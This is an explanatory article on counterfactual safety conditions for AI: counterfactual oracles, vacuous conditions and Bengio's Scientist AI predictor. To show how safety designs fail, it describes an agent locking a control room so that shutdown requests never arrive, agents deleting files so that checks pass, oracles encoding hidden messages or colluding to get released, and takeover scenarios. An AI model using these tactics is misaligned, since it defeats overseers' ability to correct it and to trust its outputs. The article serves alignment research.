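# Safety conditions on an AI's hypothetical behavior, and how an agent can satisfy them while acting freely

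## What it means to judge an agent by what it would do

A counterfactual condition is a safety requirement about what would happen in a hypothetical situation. One example is "This system would shut down if its operators told it to," which can be true of a system that nobody has ever told to shut down. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, have proposed many of these conditions. A recurring difficulty is that a system can sometimes fully meet such a condition while its actual conduct stays as unconstrained as before.

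Car emissions testing has the same structure. Regulators cannot follow every car around, so they test cars under set conditions to estimate what they emit on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. The laboratory readings accurately showed that the cars would emit little if tested, but regulators could infer almost nothing from those readings about what the cars emitted the rest of the time.

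### Agents, policies and values

An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The *state* is the situation at a given step, described fully enough to predict what each action would lead to. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Because this includes states the agent never reaches, a claim about what the agent would do in one of them is true or false even if nobody ever sees it happen.

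Many proposals also borrow from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is just a number. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the usual way of adding these numbers up. Later rewards count for less, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: a reward that comes k steps later counts for γ to the power k of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. The *value function* is the total the agent can expect from state s if it follows π:

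V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and E is the average over everything that chance might bring.

### The parts of a counterfactual condition

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to move a stack of crates, and its designer wants to limit how much it disturbs. The designer picks a *branch point*, the moment at which the hypothetical history departs from the actual one, such as just before the robot touches the first crate. What differs from then on may be an event, such as somebody pressing a stop button, or the robot's policy. A hypothetical policy used as the point of comparison is called a *default policy*, written π₀. Often π₀ is to do nothing, an action that the literature calls a *no-op* and writes ∅.

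The designer then needs a way to predict what follows, and a quantity to measure, such as the number of crates out of place. Some designs subtract the hypothetical figure from the actual one and penalize the difference. Others use the hypothetical figure as the agent's reward.

The prediction usually comes from a *rollout*, a simulated continuation of events from a given state under a specified policy. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that runs an agent and its environment together and can rewind to any step. If an analyst changes the state at that step, the simulator produces a new branch with the same past as the original run. If the analyst forces a transition that the system would never make by itself, ordinary runs hold no information about what comes next, so the analyst has to collect new rollouts from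 that point. This is common with safety conditions, because they often concern hypothetical situations that the agent never gets into.

Someone also has to decide what stays the same in the hypothetical. Philosophers call this Goodman's problem, after Nelson Goodman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates it with the claim "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." The claim depends on background facts, such as the presence of oxygen, a dry match and little wind, and it is hard to specify which facts to hold fixed without circular reasoning. In a formal model the designer makes this choice, since whatever the designer leaves unchanged stays fixed. The mathematics does not establish whether the choice was right.

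The main proposals fill in these parts differently. Some concern what people read or say. They include an oracle (a question-answering system) that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, a predictor whose training ignores the effects of its outputs, and a learner that replaces what people say with what they would have said. Others concern correction, and include an agent with nothing to gain or lose from being shut down, an agent that collects the reward it would have had if it had refused correction, and a measure of how far an agent would obey its user across the values the user might have had. Still others penalize an agent for departing from what inaction would have led to, either step by step or over a whole simulated future, or require that a safe way back always exists.

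### Conditioning, intervening and simulating an alternative past

"What happens if" can mean several things, and the different meanings can give different numbers. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an invented medical case, scaled here to 100 patients. Twenty-five patients have pneumonia and 75 do not. Sixty of the 75 without pneumonia get a drug, and none of the pneumonia patients do. In each group, 40% of patients have a hidden trait. Pneumonia patients with the trait die if they take the drug and recover if they don't, and the reverse is true for pneumonia patients without the trait. Among patients without pneumonia, those with the trait recover and the rest die, whether or not they take the drug.

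*Conditioning* on the drug means looking at the patients who actually took it. Of those 60 patients, 24 (40%) recovered. The recovery rate among the 40 untreated patients is also 40%, so the drug looks useless.

*Intervening* means giving the drug to everybody, regardless of what normally decides who gets it. The notation for this in causal models is P(recovery | do(drug)). With this intervention, 15 pneumonia patients and 30 of the others recover, for a recovery rate of 45%. If nobody gets the drug, the rate is 40%, so the drug helps somewhat. This didn't show up in the raw records because the patients it could help never received it.

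*Simulating an alternative past* starts from what happened to particular people. Of 24 patients who went untreated and died, 15 (62.5%) would have lived with the drug. The textbook section *Counterfactual Reasoning* splits this kind of calculation into steps. One first infers from the observed facts what must have been true of the patients (all 24 must have lacked the trait, and 15 of them had pneumonia). One then keeps those inferences, sets the drug to "given", and works out the result.

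A phrase like "if nobody asks the agent to stop" has the same ambiguity. Conditioning on it includes the usual reasons why nobody asks, such as the agent having behaved well. Intervening, say by blocking requests at random, leaves those reasons out. A third reading imagines an alternative past that keeps everything known about this agent on this day and changes only the request. A designer who means one of these but implements another may get a different safety property from the one intended.

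### Why designers use hypotheticals

An agent can tamper with actual outcomes. If its reward depends on what people report, it has a reason to influence their reports. Influencing them would not increase its reward if that reward depended instead on what people would have reported without its influence. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, turns this into a general design method. The designer builds a second world model that deliberately differs from the real world. The agent works out which action would be best in the invented world, then performs it in the real one. One of Holtman's agents has a terminal through which people can revise its reward function, and the method suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate them while they do it.

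Using hypotheticals also means the designer doesn't have to list every possible harm. Holtman expects any goal that humans write for a very capable agent to be somewhat inaccurate, whether they code it by hand or have a machine learn it from examples, so the agent could achieve the goal perfectly and cause serious harm on the way. A list of forbidden side effects will have gaps, but a comparison with what would have happened had the agent done nothing will include a flooded basement even if the designer never thought about basements, as long as the measure used covers the basement.

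Finally, people can check a condition on hypothetical behavior before anything goes wrong. Déletang and colleagues placed two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In the mazes that A knew, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor. Agent B still went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was there, but agent A did so with probability 0.536 because it had been following the floor. Watching A in its usual mazes would never have shown this. The researchers found it in a simulator, where a wrong turn does no harm.

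### When a condition is vacuous

In logic, a statement about all members of a set is *vacuously* true when the set is empty. A person without children can truthfully say that all their children are doctors, and also that none of them are.

Engineers who verify hardware and software have dealt with this problem for decades. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the standard example of a rule that an acknowledgment follows every request, which holds in any system that never produces a request. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem somewhere. They start from an older definition, on which a specification is vacuous if one can replace part of it with anything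 without changing the result.

AI agents have made the problem more pressing, since an agent can empty the set itself. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished a job. If a check on a file passes when the file is missing, an agent can delete the file and finish in one attempt. The researchers found 47 checks with this kind of defect in 57 agent loops from their own catalogue, in code that had already shipped and passed review. One check meant to catch invented legal citations passed an invented one because it took its search pattern from the same list of genuine references it validated against.

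A toy case shows how much an agent can gain this way. The safety condition is that the agent stops if a stop request arrives. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each day it works and nothing once it has stopped, and γ is 0.99. Each morning from the second day on, there is a 1 in 100 chance that its overseers want it stopped, and they can send the request only from a control room. One policy is to obey requests, and another is to ignore them. A third is to spend the first day permanently locking the control room, which earns nothing that day, and then work unless a request somehow arrives, in which case the agent stops. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 days, except for the value, which covers all future days.

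| Policy | Mornings when overseers want a stop | Requests sent | Requests obeyed | Days worked | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 100 | 50.3 |
| Ignore | about 10 | about 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Lock the room | about 10 | 0 | 0 | 999 | 99 |

The compliance rate, requests obeyed divided by requests sent, is 100% for the obedient agent and 0% for the one that ignores requests. The agent that locks the room receives no requests, so its rate is zero divided by zero. Because it disobeyed no request, it satisfies the condition, and an auditor who counts violations finds none. Yet on every day but one, it acts the same as the agent that ignores requests. The designer meant the condition to lower the agent's best attainable value from 100 to about 50, but the value fell only to 99. The replacement test gives the same result, since "if a stop request arrives, the agent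 works faster" is just as true over those 1,000 days.

The designer could improve the condition somewhat by using "would": if a request were to arrive, the agent would stop. On the most popular account among philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a sentence is true when the agent stops in the closest possible situations in which a request arrives, meaning those that differ least from the actual one. It is true by default only if no such situation is possible in the relevant sense, and a lock on a door does not make a request impossible. So the "would" version rules out an agent that locks the room and would also ignore any request that got through, but it does not rule out the one in the table, which would stop at once.

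The logician's sense of "vacuous" is therefore too narrow for judging safety. In a wider sense, a condition is vacuous if an agent formally satisfies it but it rules out little or nothing in the actual world. Volkswagen's test results are also vacuous in this sense, even though the tests took place and the cars passed them.

A vacuous condition is different from one that is violated or one that requires the wrong thing. The agent that ignores requests violates the condition, since about ten requests arrive and it keeps working despite all of them. Now suppose an agent operates a crane and obeys every request by halting instantly, even with the load swinging over a road. The condition is met and it changes what the agent does, so it isn't vacuous, but it only requires the agent to stop quickly, and the overseers needed it to stop safely. Stricter enforcement would deal with the agent that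 ignores requests, and a better definition of "stops" would deal with the crane. Neither helps with the locked control room, where no requests arrive.

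## Oracles rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

An *oracle* is an AI restricted to answering questions. Restricting a powerful AI in this way removes most of its ways to affect the world, but people still read its answers and act on them. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could predict that a company will go bankrupt, and turn out to be right because investors believed it and withdrew their money. A very capable oracle might persuade its operators to release it.

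In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a design they call the *counterfactual oracle*. As a worst case, they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible outputs, labelled e, would get it released and earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would output e. Operators could remove this incentive by always switching the oracle off and destroying its answer unread, but then it would have no reason to answer well and nobody would learn anything. With the counterfactual oracle, operators destroy the answer unread only on rare occasions.

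### The order of events

Each question is a separate episode, which runs as follows.

1. People ask about a quantity F that someone can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle commits to an answer, o, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether an *erasure event*, E, occurs. Its probability, ε, is small.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read o.
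5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and gives the oracle a score, which ends the episode.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is the rule for scoring an answer against the truth. Someone has to measure F in the erased episodes too. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors go on to test the treatment after an erasure.

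### Why the best answer is E(F|E)

The scoring rule S must be chosen carefully, because some rules reward the oracle for giving an answer other than the expected value of F. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of earning nothing and a 40% chance of earning 10, so its expected profit is 4. If the score is minus the absolute error, an answer of 4 averages −4.8 and an answer of 0 averages −4, so the oracle does better by answering 0. If the score is minus the squared error, 4 averages −24 and 0 averages −40. The second score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F.

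There is a whole family of these rules. For any smooth function g whose slope keeps rising, the following rule is proper:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

If μ is the expected value of F, the average score is g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o). Its derivative with respect to o is (μ − o)g″(o). This is positive when o is below μ and negative when o is above it, so the score peaks at o = μ. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error rule, apart from a term F² that the answer doesn't affect.

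Now add the erasure. The expected reward for an answer o is

E[R | o] = ε · E[S(F, o) | E, o] + (1 − ε) · 0

The factor ε scales every answer's value equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best. When an erasure occurs, nobody has seen o, so o cannot have influenced F, and E[F | E, o] equals E[F | E]. Since S is proper, the best answer is o = E(F|E), the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. The oracle no longer has a reason to output e. In read episodes e earns zero, like every other answer, because the shutdown comes first, and in erased episodes it is a bad forecast.

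Because the draw is random, conditioning on an erasure gives the same number as imposing one. This would not hold if operators chose which answers to erase, for example by destroying the ones that looked alarming.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) modeled the design as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where they don't. The actual state of the world has no path to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

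### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i. When people do see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased episodes.

For the company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle answers 6, which is exactly right in an erased episode. In a read episode, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the answer is 1.8 too low. Publishing 7.8 instead would raise the profit to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true after people read it is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x.

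In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero only in erased episodes. More training wouldn't eliminate the error in read episodes, because the oracle is learning to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. When people read a company's forecast, the company ends up earning 1.3 times the forecast. If all 26 companies come up equally often, even a perfectly trained oracle has an average squared error of about 19 in read episodes.

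Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this as a basic flaw, because the premise "nobody reads this" is false for anyone who has read the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different world from the one they are in. The criticism also applies to the "Scientist AI", a non-agentic predictor that Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. People could ask it what would happen if its output had no influence.

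One problem with self-confirming answers is that a question may have several. In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success would be 0.1 if the oracle announced 0.1, and 0.9 if it announced 0.9, so an oracle that picks between them decides the founder's future. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of values selected by a fixed mathematical rule, which leaves it no choice. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, the set is the interval from the no-information value to the self-confirming value that repeated questioning would reach. By analogy, the answer for the company above would be "between 6 and 10.5".

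Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, defends the single counterfactual number because people can understand it as what would have happened had they not seen the prediction. They would need to understand the structure of the world very well to know where a self-confirming prediction will land. Armstrong also shows that the design works without a reward. A sequence predictor can receive a special erasure message in its input and forecast what follows. Comparing its forecasts with and without that message indicates how manipulative a prediction could be. For the company, the gap between them is 4.5. But the comparison detects any kind of influence, so a forecast that prompts a useful repair would also produce a gap.

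### What the reward leaves open

If ε is 1%, people read the answer in 99 episodes out of 100, and in those the reward is zero whatever the answer leads to. An answer that starts a bank run gets the same reward as one that prevents it. So R doesn't penalize harm in the episodes where the answer could harm readers.

The design's safety depends on the oracle having no incentive to cause harm. The oracle must commit to one answer before the draw that decides whether the answer is erased. A manipulative message would usually be a poor forecast, so it would lose points if erased.

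The strength of this protection depends on how much of the answer the score determines. With a single number and squared error, only one answer is best, but missing it by a small amount δ lowers the expected reward by only ε · δ². An oracle that used every digit from the third decimal place onward to carry a message would be off by less than 0.01. With ε at 1%, the loss is less than a millionth of a point, so even a very weak motive for sending the message could outweigh it. If the answer is a long text scored on a few facts, many texts tie for the best score, and the reward is the same whether or not the text is harmless. An accurate answer can also do damage. If a forecast correctly says that a bank has a 60% chance of surviving when nobody reads the forecast, people who do read it may react in ways that make the bank fail.

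The condition therefore constrains the oracle's accuracy but barely constrains what reading the answer does to people. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, does prohibit some answers, because the oracle can choose only from a list that its designers believe to be safe. But people see the oracle's answer before it is scored, so self-fulfilling predictions become possible again.

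### Choosing the test after the answer

Paul Christiano arrived at nearly the same structure while working on the different problem of how people could supervise a machine that makes too many decisions for them to check. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs guidance. If the coin comes up heads, which happens perhaps 0.001% of the time, the system consults a human, who can take hours to reply. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. At a million decisions a day, the human would review about ten.

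Christiano calls this *counterfactual oversight*. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he compares it with the usual practice of training a system on labelled examples and then deploying it. The usual practice can fail if the world changes after training, or if the system has learned a spurious pattern, like the maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill. Under counterfactual oversight, people label a random subset of the cases the system encounters in use, chosen after the system has made its decision.

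The system commits to an answer before anything distinguishes a test case from any other. If the draw is unpredictable, bad answers are therefore as common among the tested cases as among the rest, apart from sampling luck. If 1% of answers are bad in a way that a grader would notice, the chance that 500 graded answers include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Volkswagen's software could behave differently in tests because it could detect them, but here there is nothing to detect until the answer is fixed.

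The guarantee has limits. If one answer in a million is disastrous, 500 graded answers have only a 0.05% chance of including one. The guarantee also covers only the answers themselves, not the effects of reading them, which begin after the draw. Christiano adds that if a system has a motive to cut humans out of the loop, making the loop counterfactual doesn't fundamentally change that.

Wei Dai (2019) connected counterfactual oracles to supervised learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Supervised learning means learning from examples with known correct answers, and it is "online" if it continues while the system is in use. On this reading, an erasure marks an episode as a training episode. The oracle's output must not influence the correct answer, though people may look at the question. Wei Dai found Armstrong and O'Rourke's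 description of their designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading, because several safety problems remain.

In practice, the oracle rarely gets feedback. If one answer in 1,000 is erased, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about a million questions, and people read the oracle's poor early answers in the meantime. An untrained oracle might produce a harmful message by chance. The probability is negligible for a long, specific message, since nothing steers the oracle toward it, but a short misleading forecast is much more likely. Developers can reduce the problem by first training the oracle on historical data, then using erasures to keep it up to date.

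They also need to treat episodes in which someone reads the answer as missing data. These episodes automatically score zero, which is the best possible score under squared error, so a learner that treats these zeros as real results would record every read answer as perfect. For the same reason, the oracle scores better when people read its answer, which is harmless only as long as the oracle cannot influence the draw that decides whether they do.

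Holtman's variant never erases a real answer. The oracle plans in an invented world where every answer is erased and people see a blank screen. But the learning system must then predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed such a reaction. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current one as a blank screen would.

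### Other oracles in the erased world

Erasing one oracle's answer does not erase the answers of other oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. If oracle A expects them to consult oracle B, A predicts E(F|E_A), the outcome when A's answer is erased but people may read B's. The operators wanted E(F|E_A, E_B), the outcome when they read neither answer.

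In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein expect this rule to be hard to keep, because operators will want answers to all their questions and will rephrase the ones that were erased. Answers to different questions can also be logically connected, so one answer can reveal information hidden in another. The oracle could be made to assume that every repeat is erased too, but k erasures in a row have probability ε to the power k, and the answers would describe a world of frustrated people who keep asking and never get a reply.

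The same thing can happen even if nobody breaks a rule. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. The only stable pairs of answers are self-confirming.

Suppose A and B both forecast the profit of the company that would have earned 6. Each forecast has its own 1% chance of erasure, and the market reacts the same way to whichever it sees. In the episodes that count for A, B's forecast is public 99% of the time, so A's best answer is close to 4.2 plus 0.6 times B's forecast. The same holds for B. If both start at 6 and keep adjusting to each other, they move to about 7.8, then 8.8, then 9.5. They settle near 10.4, almost at the self-confirming value of 10.5 that the design was meant to avoid, even though both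 oracles follow the design perfectly. A single draw that erased both forecasts would bring them back to 6, but rival companies would have to agree to share it.

Oracles might also cooperate deliberately. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that this takes only two counterfactual oracles, A and B. Each oracle's answer includes, perhaps in the least significant digits, the design of an AI that would give the other maximal reward. When A's answer is erased, people are probably reading B's, so A can benefit from the design in it, and likewise for B. Because the two never communicate, each has to reason that the other will cooperate if it does, which is known as *acausal trade*. Armstrong doesn't think every oracle capable of this reasoning would cooperate, since that depends on its incentives, exactly how it makes decisions and the operators' precautions.

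A commenter on Armstrong's post described a similar failure that needs no such reasoning. One oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. In the crop oracle's simulation, the published stock forecasts encode a hostile AI, which takes over farming and makes the yields encode its own program. In the stock oracle's simulation, the crop forecasts encode the hostile AI, which does the same with stock prices. Each forecast is then correct about the world its oracle simulates. The commenter proposed that each oracle simulate a world in which every computation with the same logical structure as itself outputs nothing, but it is hard to specify formally which computations those are.

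A harmful message could originate with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a hostile AI takes control in the world where the erasure happens, before the automatic system has scored the answer. It can look up the stored answer and make F match it. This gains it nothing in its own world, but it may also care about the world where the erasure didn't happen and people read the answer. It then has a reason to reward answers that would lead those readers to build a similar AI sooner. To give such an answer, the oracle only has to predict that it will score well. This breaks the step from E[F | E, o] to E[F | E] in the derivation above, because F now depends on the answer even though no human has read it.

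This requires a future AI that has unusual concerns and gains power before the question is settled. Questions that resolve within minutes leave it very little time to do so. When questions take longer to resolve, the effect can pass backward through a chain of oracles whose prediction periods overlap, so operators could stop using oracles after an erasure until the erased question has resolved. They could also cancel the oracle's reward if a takeover seems imminent, provided they notice in time.

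### What scoring and training leave unsettled

The derivation also assumes that the automatic scoring works as intended. Alex Turner objected under Wei Dai's post that a physical machine computes the score, and that making this machine hard to hack poses the same difficulties as confining an AI. He noted that the system would still be searching for ways to do harm. Wei Dai replied that the machine could be very simple, with just a stored answer, an independently produced label and a measure of the distance between them, and that it would surely be harder to corrupt than a human reader.

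Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer doesn't determine what the oracle is trying to do. A model that minimizes the true error and one that minimizes the reported error behave identically until one of them gets a chance to tamper. Even the model that minimizes the true error could do so by changing the label. Wei Dai concluded that the oracle should act as though it had no influence on the label, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

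The oracle's safety also depends largely on its caring only about the current episode. If it values the success of later copies of itself, it could put a message in every answer asking readers to release it and reward its successors. Most answers get read, so the message would soon reach someone, and that might be worth the points the oracle loses by including it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward stops at the end of the episode, but shutting a system down doesn't by itself limit what the system values.

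It is less clear whether training would produce such an oracle. A commenter named Ofer described a learning algorithm that randomizes a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long run, the surviving model is likely to be one whose behavior also leads to success in future episodes, even though the algorithm checks only the current one. Ofer later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error. Another commenter still thought that a model might come to care about later episodes, because such agents may be simpler or easier for training to find.

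Hudson and Treutlein treat this as part of a wider problem. An oracle trained on historical data has never seen a case in which its own prediction affected the outcome. Many policies fit such data equally well and behave differently only once people start using the answers. One policy predicts what will actually happen, and another predicts what would happen if the oracle had no influence. Some policies consider only the current question, while others give up accuracy now to get easier questions later. Training with random erasures rules out some of these policies, because the oracle learns from cases that looked like any others when it answered.

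Rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer still leaves it more than one way to behave. It can predict what would happen if its answer went unread and still choose its words for their effect in the real world, just as a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman may give the answer that impresses their friends. Hudson and Treutlein think a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it ignores the consequences of its predictions. They find it at least plausible that training produces oracles concerned only with the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

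## Predictors trained without regard to consequences

Random erasures don't determine what goals an oracle ends up with. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, want to settle that during training. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a *predictor*, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They call it "disinterested" because it should have no preference about what its predictions cause. The 2025 version still relied partly on hypothetical events, while the 2026 version relies mainly on restricting what can influence training.

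### Asking what would happen if the answer were deleted

In the design from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a user can ask how likely an event is, assuming somebody deletes the answer immediately. As in Holtman's variant of the counterfactual oracle, nobody actually deletes the answer, so the predictor may have no data on what happens after a deletion.

A conditional probability is a ratio:

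P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

Suppose a predictor is asked for the probability of Y, "the bank survives the year," given X, "nobody ever read the forecast of March 3." The training data include newspaper articles that quote that forecast, so P(X) and P(X and Y) are both 0, and the ratio P(X and Y)/P(X) is 0/0. An answer q only has to satisfy q × 0 = 0, so 5% and 95% both fit the training objective perfectly, and more training won't help. The paper compares this to the "principle of explosion" in logic, by which anything follows from a contradiction. This is dangerous because a hidden goal could determine the answer when the data don't.

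A question with a very improbable premise still has a correct answer, but tiny errors in the predictor's probabilities can change its answer greatly. Suppose the predictor gives deletion a probability of 10 in ten million. Routine tests account for 1 of those 10, and the bank survives 60% of the time after them. Staff panicking during a financial crisis accounts for the other 9, and the bank then survives 10% of the time. The predicted chance of survival given deletion is (1 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or 15%. If the predictor had given the panic scenario a probability of 1 in ten million instead of 9, the answer would be 35%. The two estimates of the panic scenario differ by less than one in a million, so ordinary data would almost never show which is right.

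The 2025 paper's remedy is to reject questions whose premise is impossible or falls below a small probability threshold. But if operators publish every answer, the premise "this answer gets deleted" is very improbable, so the filter would reject the question meant to isolate the predictor. Operators could fix this by deleting a random 1% of answers, but then they would have to run erasure events again.

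### Training on a fixed record of the world

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) moves the main safeguard into training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training AI models to please their users, as developers do now, amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

Scientist AI starts with software that turns each document in its data into statements that are definitely true. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's claim that its product is safe becomes a record that the company made this claim on a certain date. The predictor then has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. It is meant to explain why people say things instead of imitating them, because a system that imitates people may also pick up drives such as self-preservation.

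Training then moves the predictor, Q, toward a target called the *Bayesian posterior*, written Pₙ. Pₙ is the result of taking a *prior*, a broad set of initial probabilities for different causal explanations of the world, and updating it on the n records in the dataset. The training objective J measures how far Q is from Pₙ and equals zero only when the two agree on every question.

Events after deployment have no influence on the training run that produced the predictor. Developers must not reward it for its effects on the world or choose between saved versions of it based on their accuracy in use. They can add what they observe to the dataset for a later run. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of publishing its own answers, but bringing about a particular consequence doesn't improve its score.

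Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this system aims to publish self-confirming answers, such as 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6. If a question has several such answers, the software around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, picks one by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the least predicted harm.

### What consequence-invariance requires

Bengio and colleagues make "without regard to consequences" precise using *consequence shuffles*. A shuffle, σ, relabels possible worlds so that each keeps its past and every event keeps its prior probability. If somebody is going to toss a fair coin tomorrow, swapping heads and tails is a shuffle. Write σx and σy for the relabelled versions of statements x and y, and σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer its relabelled version. The definition then has three parts, each of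 which must hold for every shuffle:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for all questions.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for all predictors.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a step from σQ to σQ′.

In the coin example, an invariant predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. An objective with a bonus for predictors whose publication makes heads more likely is not invariant, because invariance under swapping heads and tails would require the same bonus for those that make tails more likely.

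A predictor that gives every question the same answer is invariant, because relabelling the questions doesn't change its answers. This is true whether it always answers 50% or always answers 1%, even to "Will this kill anyone?" An objective that gives all predictors the same score is also invariant, as is a training process that never changes anything. Invariance by itself can therefore be vacuous, so the design depends on J to make the predictor informative. The condition also imposes no constraint where the past already determines the future, because no shuffle can alter that part of the future.

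Accuracy alone doesn't make a predictor safe, because a predictor can steer events with correct forecasts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the published forecast gives "up" a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of "up" whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

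Invariance rules out the predictor that steers toward 10. Under the paper's assumptions, flipping the number line around zero is a shuffle, so the forecasts at 5 and −5 must mirror each other. If "up" gets 75% at 5, it must get 25% at −5, but this predictor gives it 75% in both places.

But a predictor that always pulls the number back to 0 is invariant, because its behavior is its own mirror image. A predictor that pushes toward 10 from the positive side and toward −10 from the negative side is also invariant. The protection that invariance gives against steering depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this "a critical caveat" but don't analyze it. An event like "this company takes control of the power grid" has no obvious mirror image with the same prior probability.

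The safety conditions require only the objective and the training process to be invariant, not the trained predictor, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors. If the starting point treats up and down alike, such a process is equally likely to produce a predictor that steers toward 10 or one that steers toward −10. But most of the predictors it produces could still steer toward either 10 or −10.

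### The safety theorem

The paper's main theorem is about how often training produces a dangerous predictor. Designers first specify a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind a safety filter would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit, compared with never answering anything. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).)

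Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss J. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's parameters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The bound holds because the dangerous fraction in each band is, by definition, at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that C and R are small.

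| Statement | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The posterior Pₙ is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound C × R holds | Proved, assuming a finite C exists |
| R is small | Argued |
| C is small | Argued |
| An objective that rewards consequences can't be invariant | Argued |
| The filter would be safe enough if it used Pₙ itself | Assumed |
| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data to cause harm | Assumed |

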